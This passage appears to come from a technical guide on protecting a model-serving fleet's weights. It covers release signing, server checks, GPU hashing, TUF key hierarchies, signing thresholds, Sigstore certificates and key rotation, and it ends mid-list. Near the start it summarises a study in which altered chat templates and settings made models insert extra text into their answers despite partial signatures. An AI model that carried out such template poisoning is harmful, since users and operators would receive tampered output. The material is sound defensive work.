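- Loader code runs on the server with the same permissions as the program that serves the model.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, tested signatures that cover only part of a release. They altered the template code and settings around 15 models, without changing the weights, so that harmless extra text appeared in the answers. On the five models in their main test, the text appeared in 91 to 100 percent of cases with no defense. When a signature covered the weights or packages but not the template code and settings, the text still appeared in 75 to 82 percent of cases.

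The altered code made the right decision about activating every time, even where the figures are lower, so the signature didn't catch any of the attacks. Arif and colleagues attribute the missing cases to how programs displayed, parsed or filtered the answers. They argue that signing the whole release and checking it at the time of use would block the attack by construction. They didn't measure this, but it follows because any edit to a listed file changes its digest. This protection covers only edits made after signing, so a release still passes the check if its developer signs an altered template.

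NVIDIA describes model signing as covering supporting code, documentation and datasets as well as weights. It uses the same format for agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents. One signature covers the whole folder tree (NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* gives the layout). The serving program, its libraries and the hardware drivers are outside the model's folder, so the example operator has to sign those separately, usually as a container image.

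Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option to ignore chosen paths when signing or verifying. This is useful for temporary files, but an attacker can put files in any ignored path and no digest will cover them. The server's own settings should therefore determine which paths to ignore, and the example operator doesn't need to ignore any.

### The server's checks, in order

A server should do the cheap checks first, and should not interpret any downloaded text before it has checked the signature on it. For the example fleet, this gives six steps:

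1. Take the trusted public key from the server's own disk image, never from the download.
2. Check the signature on the envelope exactly as it arrived. Then confirm that the payload is a model manifest and not some other statement signed with the same key, such as a test report.
3. Check that the release is the right model and is not out of date.
4. Compare the files in the folder with the list. Reject the release if anything is missing or extra.
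5. Hash every file and compare the results with the manifest.
6. Load exactly the bytes that passed.

The OpenSSF format has no obvious place for the information step 3 needs. It has an optional section for custom fields, but Maruseac and colleagues said support for it was still to come. The example operator therefore writes the model's name, a release number and an expiry date in `release.json`. The server hashes this file first, compares the result with the manifest, and rejects any release whose number is lower than the highest it has accepted.

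A newly installed server has no such history, so an attacker could give it last week's release. The expiry date limits how long this works. If each release expires ten days after signing and a new one comes out every seven, the attacker has three days in which the old one still works. The operator has to sign a release every week, even when the model hasn't changed, because new servers won't start once the latest release has expired. To return to the week-29 weights, the operator can sign them again under a new number, and the servers will accept them as an ordinary release.

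Step 4 is easy to neglect because a folder looks fine when every listed file has the right digest. Model-loading programs often search a folder for files with particular names, so if an attacker adds an adapter that the program picks up automatically, the model changes even though all 36 listed files pass. A missing file can do harm too, since many programs use default settings when they find no configuration. The server should also reject paths that lead out of the release folder, including through links.

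According to the Coalition for Secure AI, one advantage of separate digests is that users can check only the files they need, for example when a model hub offers the same weights in two formats. Checking only some files conflicts with the rule against extra files. A fleet operator can avoid the conflict by making a separate manifest for exactly the files its servers load.

### Loading the bytes that passed

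Suppose a server hashes all 36 files at 9:00 and the serving program opens them at 9:01. Anyone who can write to the folder has a minute to replace a file. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. It can last much longer when a program maps the model files into memory, as many do, because the operating system then reads each part from disk only when the program first needs it, and may read it again later.

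*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a paper from Intel Labs, treats this gap as one of the main faults of current systems. Yet its sample loader hashes the model file and then passes the file's path to a function that reads it again from disk, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. Unless the caller supplies keys for a signature check, the sample also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with anything. Sample code often omits such details, but this matters because operators copy it.

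The most direct remedy is to read the data once. The server copies a chunk into memory that other programs can't write to, hashes that copy, and sends the same copy to the GPU, the processor that runs the model. With chunk digests, the server needs a buffer of only 64 MB, whereas with one digest per file it must either hold nearly 5 GB at a time or load the data provisionally and discard it if the digest is wrong.

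Another remedy is the Linux feature fs-verity, which makes a file read-only and stores a tree of hashes for it. The operating system then checks each block whenever a program reads it, including on later reads. A simpler remedy is to let only the checking program write to the folder. This stops other ordinary programs from changing the files, but not an administrator. An attacker with full control of the server can defeat all of these remedies.

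### When a check fails

Kliukovkin recommends that a server fail closed, meaning that it refuses to load a model unless every check clearly succeeds. An unreadable manifest or a check that takes too long should also count as a failure. A server that fails open, loading the model despite such errors, gives an attacker an easy way in, because causing an error is usually easier than forging a signature.

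Failing closed doesn't have to take the service down. A server that is already running the week-29 model can keep running it while it rejects the week-30 files. If the operator sends each release to 50 servers first, a mistake in the manifest will stop only one percent of the fleet. The main risk is a restart, so each server might keep the last good release on disk, which takes another 140 GB, and check it again before loading it.

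Someone will eventually want an exception to these checks, probably urgently. The operator can provide one as a signed exception that names one manifest digest, a group of servers and an expiry time a few hours away. Two people would sign it together with a separate emergency key. This is better than a setting that turns the checks off, which would let anyone who can change the fleet's configuration load any weights, and which people tend to forget to turn back. The signed exception could reasonably waive the freshness check. It shouldn't waive the digest checks, because nobody has approved a file with the wrong digest, and the emergency key can be used to sign a corrected manifest just as quickly.

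### What it costs to hash 140 GB

Hashing is the only check that takes noticeable time. An early README for Sigstore's model-signing tool lists 1.8 seconds for verifying a 14 GB model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* estimates 50 to 100 hours of sequential work for 10,000 models of 50 GB each. And *Sentry*, the GPU system mentioned earlier, reports that a CPU needed up to 26 seconds for a model of 8.6 GB. If time grows in proportion to size, the example model would take between 18 seconds and seven minutes:

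| Source | Published figure | Implied speed | Time for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore | 14 GB in 1.8 seconds | 7.8 GB/s | 18 seconds |
| *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* | 500 TB in 50 to 100 hours | 1.4 to 2.8 GB/s | 50 to 100 seconds |
| *Sentry* | 8.6 GB in up to 26 seconds | 0.33 GB/s | 7 minutes |

The choice of hash function explains part of the spread, and the number of cores also matters. The 26 seconds is the upper end of a range across several functions, and many processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. The figures in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification* don't fully agree. It gives "several minutes" for 100 GB, but its fleet estimate implies 36 to 72 seconds.

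Reading the model from a solid-state disk at 7 GB per second takes 20 seconds, and downloading it at 10 gigabits per second takes almost two minutes. A server that hashes several files at once while reading them therefore waits mostly for the disk or the network. Even at 100 seconds per server, the weekly check uses about 139 of the fleet's 840,000 server-hours, or less than 0.02 percent. The delay matters more when demand jumps and the operator is waiting for new servers to start.

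*Sentry*, which appeared in October 2025, moves the hashing to the GPU. It cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block in a separate GPU thread. It then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets thousands of threads work at once. The example model would have about 17 million blocks and need 25 rounds of pairing.

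The layers of a model are scattered in GPU memory, so *Sentry* offers three ways to hash them. The first copies them all into one contiguous block, which takes as much extra memory as the model. The second hashes each layer separately, which is useful when fine-tuning has changed only a few layers, but slow for a model with many small ones. The third uses a lookup table to read the layers where they are. For GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, this needed only 54 MB of extra memory.

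The third way was usually the fastest. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation GPU, it ran 11 to 269 times as fast as on the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. SHA-256 gained the least because CPUs already handle it well. Its best result was 52 times as fast, on an NVIDIA A100. If the 269-fold gain and the 26 seconds refer to the same test, the GPU took about a tenth of a second.

A fleet operator would probably see smaller gains than these. The baseline was a CPU hashing the model as one sequential stream, although the test machine had 64 cores. An operator that hashes 30 files in parallel already gets much of the benefit. The example model is also 16 times the size of GPT2-XL, the largest model tested, and wouldn't fit on a single card. The operator would therefore have to make reference digests for each GPU's share of the weights, in the exact layout in which the serving program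 stores them. A tree digest also differs from an ordinary SHA-256 digest of the same data, so signer and server have to use the same method.

Checking in GPU memory closes most of the gap between checking and use, and it works when weights travel from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU. But the check happens after the loading program has processed the files, which is too late for some older model formats that can run code when opened. It also can't cover the tokenizer or the chat template, which never enter GPU memory. For signing, *Sentry* copies the private key to the GPU, which rules out keeping the key inside a hardware device, but an operator could still use *Sentry* for checking alone.

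The Intel Labs design in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification*, also from October 2025, builds a similar tree with code for Intel's GPUs. It handles models larger than the GPU's memory by hashing one chunk at a time. It also aims to hash inside a protected area that covers both processor and GPU, so that the hardware could attest to the check itself, but this depends on an Intel feature that the paper describes as upcoming. The design is meant to cut the time for 100 GB from minutes to seconds, but the paper gives no measured times. Parallel hashing on the CPU is good enough for a fleet with weekly releases. The case for the GPU is stronger for an operator that wants to recheck weights every hour while the model is running.

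### Who signs models

NVIDIA, the clearest example of adoption, uses the OpenSSF format to sign every model it publishes in NGC, its catalog of AI software. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to check the signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI says NVIDIA began signing these models in March 2025 and calls NGC the first major model hub to do so at scale. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets, has also integrated the format. But signing an entire release is still rare on open hubs, according to Arif and colleagues, because developers treat templates and settings as files to copy and edit.

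A signature in a catalog protects only the users who check it. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares checksums of the files it downloads, but NVIDIA describes signature verification as a separate step with its own tool. The checksums catch damaged downloads, but whether they catch a deliberate swap depends on where the expected values come from.

NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, but the Coalition for Secure AI advises signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. It also advises adding a second signature at publication. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes that the training program sign the model automatically when saving it. The example operator's release key would then approve only weights that already had a valid signature from the training system.

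The Coalition for Secure AI divides adoption into three levels. At the first, which the example fleet has reached, a signature ties the model's files to their maker. The second links signatures, so a fine-tuned model's record points to the signed model it came from. The third adds structured claims about how the developer built and tested the model, and software that accepts or rejects models based on those claims. None of the levels, as described, requires a server to check that a release is current, so a fleet could reach the third and still load an outdated model.

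The coalition expects organizations at different levels to exchange models, and recommends that a demanding system "gracefully degrade" its checks when a partner supplies only a basic signature. This is risky if the server relaxes its checks automatically, because an attacker could delete the detailed records from a third-level release and the server would treat it as a genuine first-level one. The operator can prevent this by fixing in advance which records each signer's releases must have.

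## Arranging signing keys in a hierarchy

So far the example operator has one private key, and all 5,000 servers trust the matching public key. Replacing that public key means reaching every server, so the operator should lock the private key in a safe. But somebody needs the private key every week to sign a release. A program also needs it every hour to sign a new statement, without which servers can't tell whether the release is current, so the key can't stay in the safe.

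*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes 2008 break-ins at two Linux publishers, Fedora and Red Hat, which show how much can depend on one key. Fedora kept its key on the signing server, protected by a passphrase that staff typed whenever they signed something, so an intruder who recorded the keystrokes could have used the key. Fedora then sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same. Red Hat kept its key in custom hardware and believed it never leaked. The intruder still got Red Hat's system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, and Red Hat had no secure way to make its users' machines reject them.

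A hierarchy gives these jobs to different keys. People use the most powerful keys least often, and the keys in constant use can do little harm.

### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, or TUF, so that a publisher could lose some of its keys without losing its users' machines. The specification by The Update Framework defines four required roles. Each role has its own keys and a threshold, which is the number of different keys that must sign. Each signs one kind of record:

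- The root role lists the public keys and threshold for every role, including its own. Servers have a first copy of this record in their disk image.
- The targets role lists the files that servers may install, with their lengths and digests. It can delegate some of this work to other keys.
- The snapshot role lists the current version number of every targets record, including the delegated ones.
- The timestamp role gives the digest of the current snapshot record, and its own record expires soon.

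The example operator needs to list only one file per release, the manifest, because the manifest already covers the 140 GB of weights. When the week-30 release appears, a server does the following:

1. It looks for a newer root record and reads the current keys from it.
2. It downloads the timestamp record and checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number, which must not be lower than the last one it accepted.
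3. If the snapshot has changed, it downloads the new one and checks it against the digest in the timestamp record. It also checks the snapshot's own signature and expiry date.
4. It downloads the targets record and the delegated record for its model. Their versions must match those in the snapshot.
5. It finds the manifest's digest in the delegated record, downloads the manifest and compares the two. Then it hashes the weights as before.

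Most of the time nothing has changed, and the server stops after step 2.

The manifest stops an attacker from mixing files within one release, and the snapshot does the same across releases. If the operator publishes an adapter separately from the main model, a storage attacker might send a server the week-30 adapter with the week-29 model. The snapshot lists which versions were current at the same time, so the server rejects the pair.

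The timestamp record could in principle do this job too. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives two main reasons for keeping the records apart. First, servers download the timestamp often, so it should be small, whereas the snapshot grows with the number of delegations. In a trial by Samuel and colleagues with Python's public library collection, more than 8,000 delegations made the snapshot about 1.5 MB. Second, the timestamp key has to be online, while the snapshot key can be offline. The example fleet has only a few delegations, so it gains little from the smaller download.

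### The example fleet's keys

The operator sends each release to 50 servers first and to the other 4,950 later. It gives each group its own release key, and a second model family would get its own keys. The lifetimes in the table are plausible choices, not values that TUF prescribes.

| Key | Where it is and who uses it | Life of the key | Life of what it signs | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
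| Root: five keys, three needed | Offline hardware tokens in five places, one keyholder each | 5 years | 1 year | Nothing with one or two. With three, approve other keys and send any weights to all 5,000 servers |
| Production release: three keys, two needed | Hardware tokens of three release managers, who sign weekly | 1 year | 30 days | Nothing with one. With two, approve malicious weights for this model on 4,950 servers, if the thief can also publish them |
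| Test release: one key | Cloud key service; only the test system can use it | 90 days | 30 days | The same, but only on the 50 test servers |
| Snapshot: one key | Cloud key service; only the publishing program can use it | 1 year | 10 days | Nothing alone. With the timestamp key, combine old and new records |
| Timestamp: one key | Separate cloud account; a program uses it every hour | 90 days | 1 day | Hide new releases for up to ten days, or block updates until the operator replaces the key |

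The five root keyholders also sign the top-level targets record, using the same tokens. Sigstore's *root-signing* describes the same arrangement, which limits the number of offline keys. The keyholders need to sign that record again only when a release key changes or the record is about to expire.

The targets record limits each release key to a pattern of file paths. The production key might get `prod/example-70b/*` and the test key `test/example-70b/*`. A server has to check a file's path against every delegation above the key that signed, so a release manager who delegates further can't grant authority over paths outside the manager's own pattern. An asterisk shouldn't match across a folder boundary, so the production key's pattern doesn't cover a manifest one folder deeper. The operator should also mark each delegation as terminating. Otherwise, a server that finds no manifest under the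 first matching key will try any later key with an overlapping pattern.

TUF doesn't specify which path a server should request. If a production server's settings point to the `test` folder, it will follow TUF correctly and still accept a model approved only with the test key. The operator therefore has to protect that setting as carefully as the root record.

With a separate timestamp key, the release managers no longer have to prove freshness. A replayed timestamp works for at most one day, compared with three days for a replayed release in the earlier design. The release can stay valid for 30 days, so the managers don't have to sign anything in a week with no changes. But if the timestamp program fails for a whole day, no server can start unless it is granted an exception. Sigstore's older set-up kept its timestamp record valid for two weeks, which allows longer outages but gives an attacker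 more time.

### What the thief's column leaves out

Someone who steals the timestamp key can hide new releases only until the last genuine snapshot expires. The thief can also sign a timestamp with a very high version number, so that servers treat every genuine one as outdated. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. The root keyholders can end it by approving a new timestamp key, because servers then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot records.

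TUF gives less protection against theft of the release keys in practice than in theory. In the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, a thief who has only the targets keys can't install anything, because an update also needs signatures from the snapshot and timestamp keys. But programs hold those keys, and if the publishing program signs a new snapshot whenever a valid release record arrives, a thief who has the targets keys and can upload a record gets the other two signatures without stealing any more keys. Samuel and colleagues concede that with automated signing the targets role may have "essentially full responsibility" for the content of updates. The operator should therefore guard the production release keys as if they were enough by themselves to install a malicious update.

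Expiry dates also limit a thief only if servers enforce them. Docker's *CVE-2026-54787* describes a 2026 flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking signatures. Operators could give a long-lived key an expiry date, but the library didn't compare that date with the time of signing, so someone who obtained an expired key could keep using it. If an attacker turns back a server's clock, the server won't detect that a record has expired, but it will still reject version numbers lower than the last one it received.

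### Keeping keys in hardware

A hardware token or a hardware security module (a larger device for servers) generates a private key and, like the security chips discussed earlier, uses it without revealing it. Cloud key services offer something similar over a network, with access to the cloud account determining who can use the key.

As the Red Hat case shows, keeping a signing key in hardware prevents an intruder from copying it but not from misusing it. A small USB token has no screen to show a release manager what it is about to sign, so an intruder on the manager's computer can display the right manifest and send a different one to the token. This attack is much harder if two managers compute the manifest's digest on separate computers and compare the results before signing.

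Outsiders may want evidence that a key is in hardware. YubiKeys, a common brand of token, come with a certificate from the maker that can be used to show a key was generated inside the device. Sigstore publishes these certificates for the root keys of its public signing service, alongside the public keys.

An offline key should also be generated offline. Foundries.io, a platform for managing connected devices, first creates each customer's root key online, and it used to email the initial keys to customers. Its guide *Offline Factory TUF Keys* tells customers to replace that root key with one they generate themselves, and then to rotate it at least once a year.

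### Thresholds of signers

Suppose each root key has a 1% chance of theft over some period, independently of the others. With one key, the chance that someone can forge a root record is 1 in 100. With five keys and a threshold of three, a forger needs at least three of them. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five:

*P = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00000985*

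That is about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times lower than with one key. TUF needs no special mathematics for this, since the record carries a list of ordinary signatures. The server must count different keys rather than signatures, because otherwise a thief with one key could sign three times.

The weak part of the calculation is the assumption that the keys are compromised independently. If two of the five tokens are in the same office safe, and a burglar gets both or neither, the chance of forgery rises to about 1 in 3,400. With three tokens in that safe, it is 1 in 100 again, as if there were a single key. Even a very unlikely shared cause can account for most of the risk. If there is a 0.1% chance that one event exposes all five keys, such as a bad random-number generator or an administrator who manages every keyholder's laptop, the total chance of forgery is about 1 in 1,000.

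According to CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), Sigstore chose five root keyholders from different companies and regions for its public service, and they created their keys on hardware tokens during a live stream. Any three could sign. But all five used YubiKeys, and in September 2024 Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* disclosed a flaw in a cryptographic library inside older models that let an attacker recover certain kinds of private key. The Sigstore contributor jku believed that the flaw affected some or all of the root keyholders' tokens (*yubikey updates*).

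To steal a key through the flaw, an attacker needed the token, its PIN and specialized equipment. The flaw therefore did not expose all five keys at once, and jku didn't consider replacement urgent. Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates, so a keyholder can avoid the flaw only by getting a new token or using a different type of key. A flaw that could be exploited remotely would have made the threshold almost worthless. For this reason, Samuel and colleagues recommend using different types of key, generated by different software, although their own first version supported only one type.

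A fleet operator can store keys on separate tokens in separate places more easily than it can spread them across separate companies. If all five keyholders work for the operator, one executive can instruct them all. The threshold then protects against a thief or a single dishonest employee, but not against an operator that wants to misreport.

TUF permits a threshold of one signature. A status page that Thomson Reuters (2026) published for its TUF repository in June shows that the root and targets roles each require one signature, and both signatures come from the same account. The repository has the roles and expiry dates of the full design, but anyone who takes over that signer's keys gains control of the whole repository.

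### The risk of being locked out

Every extra signature that a threshold demands is another key that the operator can't afford to lose. If each key also has a 1% chance of loss, through a broken token, a forgotten PIN or a keyholder nobody can reach, the two risks compare as follows:

| Signatures needed | Chance of forgery | Chance of lock-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
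| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 34 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

Requiring three of five keys is a good choice because a thief must steal three, while the owners can lose two and still sign. Requiring every key is a bad choice because losing one makes signing impossible. The same is true of decryption. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key for decrypting its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, on Schneier on Security, recounts that one trustee lost a key and nobody could count the votes. IACR held the vote again from November 21 to December 20. The journalist Turner reported that it was also adopting a threshold of two out of three.

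A hierarchy makes a lock-out less sudden. If the example operator loses three root keys, its release keys keep working until the root record expires, which may be months away. The software project Shyft had a mild case of this in 2026. According to Shyft's *Operational Signing Keys*, the only recoverable copy of its root key was on an encrypted backup device that nobody could read. The project kept signing releases with lower keys on another token until it had made a new root. For a fleet, the hard part is getting 5,000 servers to trust the new root, since the old root keys can't be used to authorize it.

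### Compared with an ordinary certificate chain

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a name. The OpenSSF format accepts chains of certificates, in which a root key can certify an intermediate key that certifies the signing key. For the example operator, such a chain is less work than TUF.

A thief who steals any one key in the chain can forge a release, because no link requires a second signature. If the root, intermediate and signing keys each have a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that somebody can forge a release is about 3%. The hierarchy is convenient for the operator because the intermediate and signing keys allow the root to stay offline.

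The risk is larger when the root belongs to an outside company. Samuel and colleagues recall that VeriSign, a certificate authority, issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. They add that many programs read the address for checking whether a certificate is still valid from the certificate itself, so a forged certificate may be hard to revoke. TUF avoids outside authorities, and an operator can do the same with a private chain that starts from its own root.

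Even a private certificate chain establishes only who may sign. A server can't use it to determine which release is current or which releases belong together, and an ordinary certificate has no field that limits a key to one model's folder. The operator could add a custom field, release numbers and a signed freshness statement, and write the software to enforce them, but that would mean rebuilding a good part of TUF. For a laboratory with ten servers, a private chain and the release number from the earlier design may well be enough.

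### Short-lived certificates tied to an identity

Sigstore, the free signing service mentioned earlier, takes another approach to the release key: it lets the signer throw the key away after one use. Its certificate authority, Fulcio, issues certificates that last ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* sets out most of the steps:

1. The release manager's computer generates a new key pair in memory.
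2. The manager logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and gets a token. This is a short signed statement of who logged in, who checked it and when the token expires.
3. The computer sends Fulcio the token and the public key. It also signs the identity in the token with the new private key, to prove that it holds that key.
4. Fulcio fetches the identity provider's public keys and checks the token, then checks the proof.
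5. Fulcio writes a certificate that contains the public key, the manager's identity and the name of the identity provider.
6. Fulcio enters a preliminary version in a public log of certificates. The log returns a signed promise to include it, and Fulcio puts the promise into the final certificate and signs that.
7. The computer signs the manifest and destroys the private key. A second log, Rekor, records when this happened, so that a server can later tell that the certificate was still valid.

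An automated system can go through the same steps without a person, using a token that identifies a workload, such as a particular GitHub workflow.

This removes the long-lived release key, along with the need to store it, back it up and revoke it after a theft. Someone who breaks into the manager's computer on Thursday won't find the key that signed Monday's release. According to Sigstore's documentation for Fulcio, publishers with long-lived certificates also have to re-sign everything before the certificates expire.

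Servers must also check that a model's signature came from the expected signer. IBM, which signs models with Sigstore, tells users to check for a specific IBM email address and identity provider. If a server accepted any valid Sigstore signature, anyone with a Google account could sign a model that the server would accept.

This arrangement still requires trust in the account, the identity provider and Fulcio. Sigstore's *Security model* says that if someone takes over an account or an identity provider, Fulcio might issue certificates to the wrong person, and that a compromised Fulcio might do so for any identity. Email logins also require trust in Dex, a Sigstore service that, as *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* explains, accepts the login and issues its own token to Fulcio. A thief must physically take a release manager's hardware token, whereas an account can be taken over remotely or by an administrator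 who resets the password.

Sigstore requires servers to reject certificates that aren't in its public log, so a thief has to leave a public trace. But Fulcio doesn't monitor the log for its users. The example operator could easily do this itself, because it signs one production release a week and a certificate at any other time would be suspicious. However, it would detect the theft only afterward, perhaps after servers had loaded the weights.

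The TUF specification forbids online keys for any role that servers ultimately trust for the files they install. Fulcio's key, by contrast, is online, and it can be used to certify any signer, so it is more powerful than any single release key. Sigstore's design accepts that risk and relies on a record that makes misuse visible. That seems worthwhile for software from thousands of volunteers, who would otherwise lose their keys or never sign at all. A fleet with three release managers gains less from this tradeoff, because it can buy each of them a hardware token.

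Researchers have proposed ways to distribute this trust. *DiVerify* (2024) requires the signer to pass a threshold number of identity checks, so compromising one provider isn't enough, and reports little overhead in a prototype built on Sigstore. OpenPubkey binds the signer's key to the login token and needs no certificate authority. But *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) notes that this requires changes to verification software built for certificates.

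An operator can also run its own Fulcio instance. This keeps outside companies out of the chain, but the operator has to guard the authority's key and install its certificate on every server. Petrov (2026) describes building a private Sigstore in an isolated network. After getting signing and checking to work, Petrov used TUF to deliver the trusted certificates to every environment and keep them up to date. Sigstore's public service also distributes Fulcio's root certificate through TUF, under the root keys of its five keyholders. So short-lived certificates can replace the release keys in a hierarchy, but they still need an offline root above them. For the example fleet, they fit best in the test environment, where many automated jobs sign many models and a mistake reaches only 50 servers.

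### Keys derived from one master secret

In a derived key tree, the operator stores one secret and computes all the others from it, as AWS does when it derives keys by date and region. For the example fleet, the first two levels might be:

*K_prod = HMAC(master, "production")*

*K_70b = HMAC(K_prod, "example-70b")*

In a shared-secret scheme, these keys make the tags. They can also be used to create signing keys, because Ed25519, a common signature algorithm, computes its private key from 32 random-looking bytes, which is what HMAC with SHA-256 produces.

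The attraction of a hierarchy is that one slip of paper in a safe can restore every key. As with AWS's keys, a thief who gets *K_70b* can't compute the keys above it in the tree. But *K_prod* is enough to compute the key of every production model, including models the operator hasn't created yet.

Stealing the root keys of a TUF hierarchy is also disastrous, but easier to detect. The root keys can approve new release keys but can't reveal the existing ones, so the thief has to show servers a forged root record that lists new keys. The operator can look for such records. In a derived tree, a thief who has the root secret can compute the release managers' own private keys, so no new key appears. An auditor can't tell the thief's signatures from genuine ones, and the operator has to replace every key in the tree at once.

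With some derivation methods, a leaked child key can also expose its parent. Bitcoin wallets often use a method that lets anyone with the parent's public data compute the children's public keys. Each child's private key is the parent's private key plus a number computed from that public data. If one child's private key leaks, a thief who has the public data can subtract the number to get the parent's private key, and then compute all the other children's. The standard these wallets follow also offers "hardened" derivation, which prevents this, but then nobody can compute the children's public keys from the parent's public data.

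Deriving keys from one master secret can also remove a threshold's protection without anyone noticing. An operator might derive all five root keys this way to avoid being locked out, then give them to five keyholders in different cities. Anyone who finds the master secret can then sign as all five, and if it has the same 1% chance of theft as any other key, the chance of forgery is back to about 1 in 100. Derivation is much safer for the MAC keys that authenticate the servers' status reports, since the operator has to know all of those keys anyway.

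## Rotating keys and recovering from a stolen one

The example operator's keys have planned lifetimes, from 90 days for the timestamp key to five years for the root keys. Rotation replaces a key at the end of its lifetime, and the operator can prepare for it weeks ahead. After a theft, the operator needs revocation, a signed notice that servers must no longer accept a key or a release. Until the servers receive that notice, the thief can keep producing signatures they accept.

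### Changing a release key on schedule

An operator that installs one bare public key on each server has to rotate it in a fixed order:

1. Send every server the new public key and leave the old one in place.
2. Wait until every server has confirmed that it has the new key.
3. Start signing releases with the new private key.
4. Delete the old public key from every server, then destroy the old private key.

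If the operator starts step 3 when 99 percent of the servers have confirmed, the other 50 servers will reject the next release. If it never finishes step 4, a thief can use either private key, which is worse than before the rotation.

TUF makes this easier because servers get new keys and new releases through the same set of records. The root keyholders sign a targets record that lists the new release key, and each server reads that record before it looks at a release. The old and new keys never have to be valid at the same time. For the test group, which has a single release key, the operator signs the current release record with both keys and then publishes the targets record that replaces the old key with the new one. Each server can then verify one of the two signatures, whether or not it has read the new targets record.

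In production, where two of three managers must sign a release, the operator should replace one manager's key at a time, without listing the old and new keys together. A manager with two listed keys could approve a release alone. Before the root keyholders swap a key, the other two managers sign the current release record, so it still has two valid signatures after the swap and nobody has to sign it again. With one swap every four months, each key lasts a year.

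### Replacing the root

The root record lists the timestamp key, so every new timestamp key requires a new root record. With a new key every 90 days, three of the five root keyholders have to sign about four times a year. The operator could reduce this to once a year by listing a year's timestamp keys in one record, but all of those keys would then work from the first day, and a thief would need to steal only one of them.

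To change the root keys, The Update Framework requires signatures under both the old root and the new one. The example operator therefore needs signatures from three of the old record's five keys and three of the new record's five. Servers use the old signatures to check that keyholders they already trust approved the change. The new signatures show that the incoming keyholders have working private keys, which prevents the operator from switching the fleet to keys nobody can use. If only one of the five keys changes, three of the remaining keyholders can meet both requirements with one signature each.

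A server with root version *N* then updates as follows:

1. It requests version *N* + 1.
2. If that version exists, the server checks it against the keys in version *N* and against the keys in version *N* + 1. It also checks that the version number has gone up by exactly one.
3. It replaces version *N* with version *N* + 1 and starts again from step 1.
4. When it finds no newer version, it checks the expiry date of the last one it accepted.

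### Servers that missed several rotations

Suppose a spare server has spent 15 months in a warehouse with root version 12, and the current version is 17. Version 12 expired about three months ago, but the server can still use its keys to check version 13, then use version 13 to check version 14, and so on. Only version 17 has to be unexpired. The operator therefore has to keep every old root record available for download. If someone deletes version 15, the server will stop at version 14, which lists a timestamp key the operator has since replaced, so it will reject the current timestamp record.

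If the keyholders forget to renew the current root record, all 5,000 servers will refuse updates once it expires. This is easy to repair. The keyholders sign the next version, and the servers accept it because they check the expiry only of the last record in the chain. If too many root keys are lost, the keyholders can't sign a version the servers will accept, and someone would have to install a new root on every machine by hand.

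Old root keys remain dangerous to servers that haven't updated. A thief with three keys from version 12 could sign a false version 13 and give it to the spare server, which couldn't detect the forgery. Servers already on version 17 would ignore it. The operator should destroy retired root keys and reinstall long-idle machines from a current disk image instead of updating them over the network.

The theft of three current root keys is worse still, because the thief and the operator can each sign a valid version 18, and a server will accept whichever arrives first. No signed message can resolve this conflict, so the operator has to deliver the new root another way, such as by reinstalling the servers.

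### Replacing a shared secret

If the same fleet used one HMAC secret, the operator would have to deliver a new secret to 5,000 machines over a confidential channel, whereas it could publish a new public key openly.

Replacing a stolen shared secret is also hard to time. If servers accept both secrets during the change, whoever stole the old one can keep forging. If they accept only the new one, any server that hasn't received it will reject the next release. The operator therefore has to reach all the servers at nearly the same time, and may not know which of its channels the thief can read. Encrypting the new secret with the old one doesn't protect it from the thief, who can decrypt it. And if the secret leaked from a server that the attacker still controls, sending the new secret to all 5,000 servers gives it to the attacker too.

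If each server has its own secret, a single leak requires delivering only one new secret, but a break-in at the key store still requires delivering 5,000. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes a theft of this kind from the security company RSA in 2011. The attackers took the secrets that SecurID tokens use to generate login codes, and tens of millions of people relied on those tokens.

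Keys in devices that customers already own can be especially costly to replace. In October 2026, Keystone, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, said a break-in at its website had exposed the key used to tell genuine wallets from counterfeits. It planned to destroy 18,835 devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

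### The first hours after a theft

Suppose a thief has obtained the keys of two production release managers, which is enough to approve malicious weights. The operator's response has six parts:

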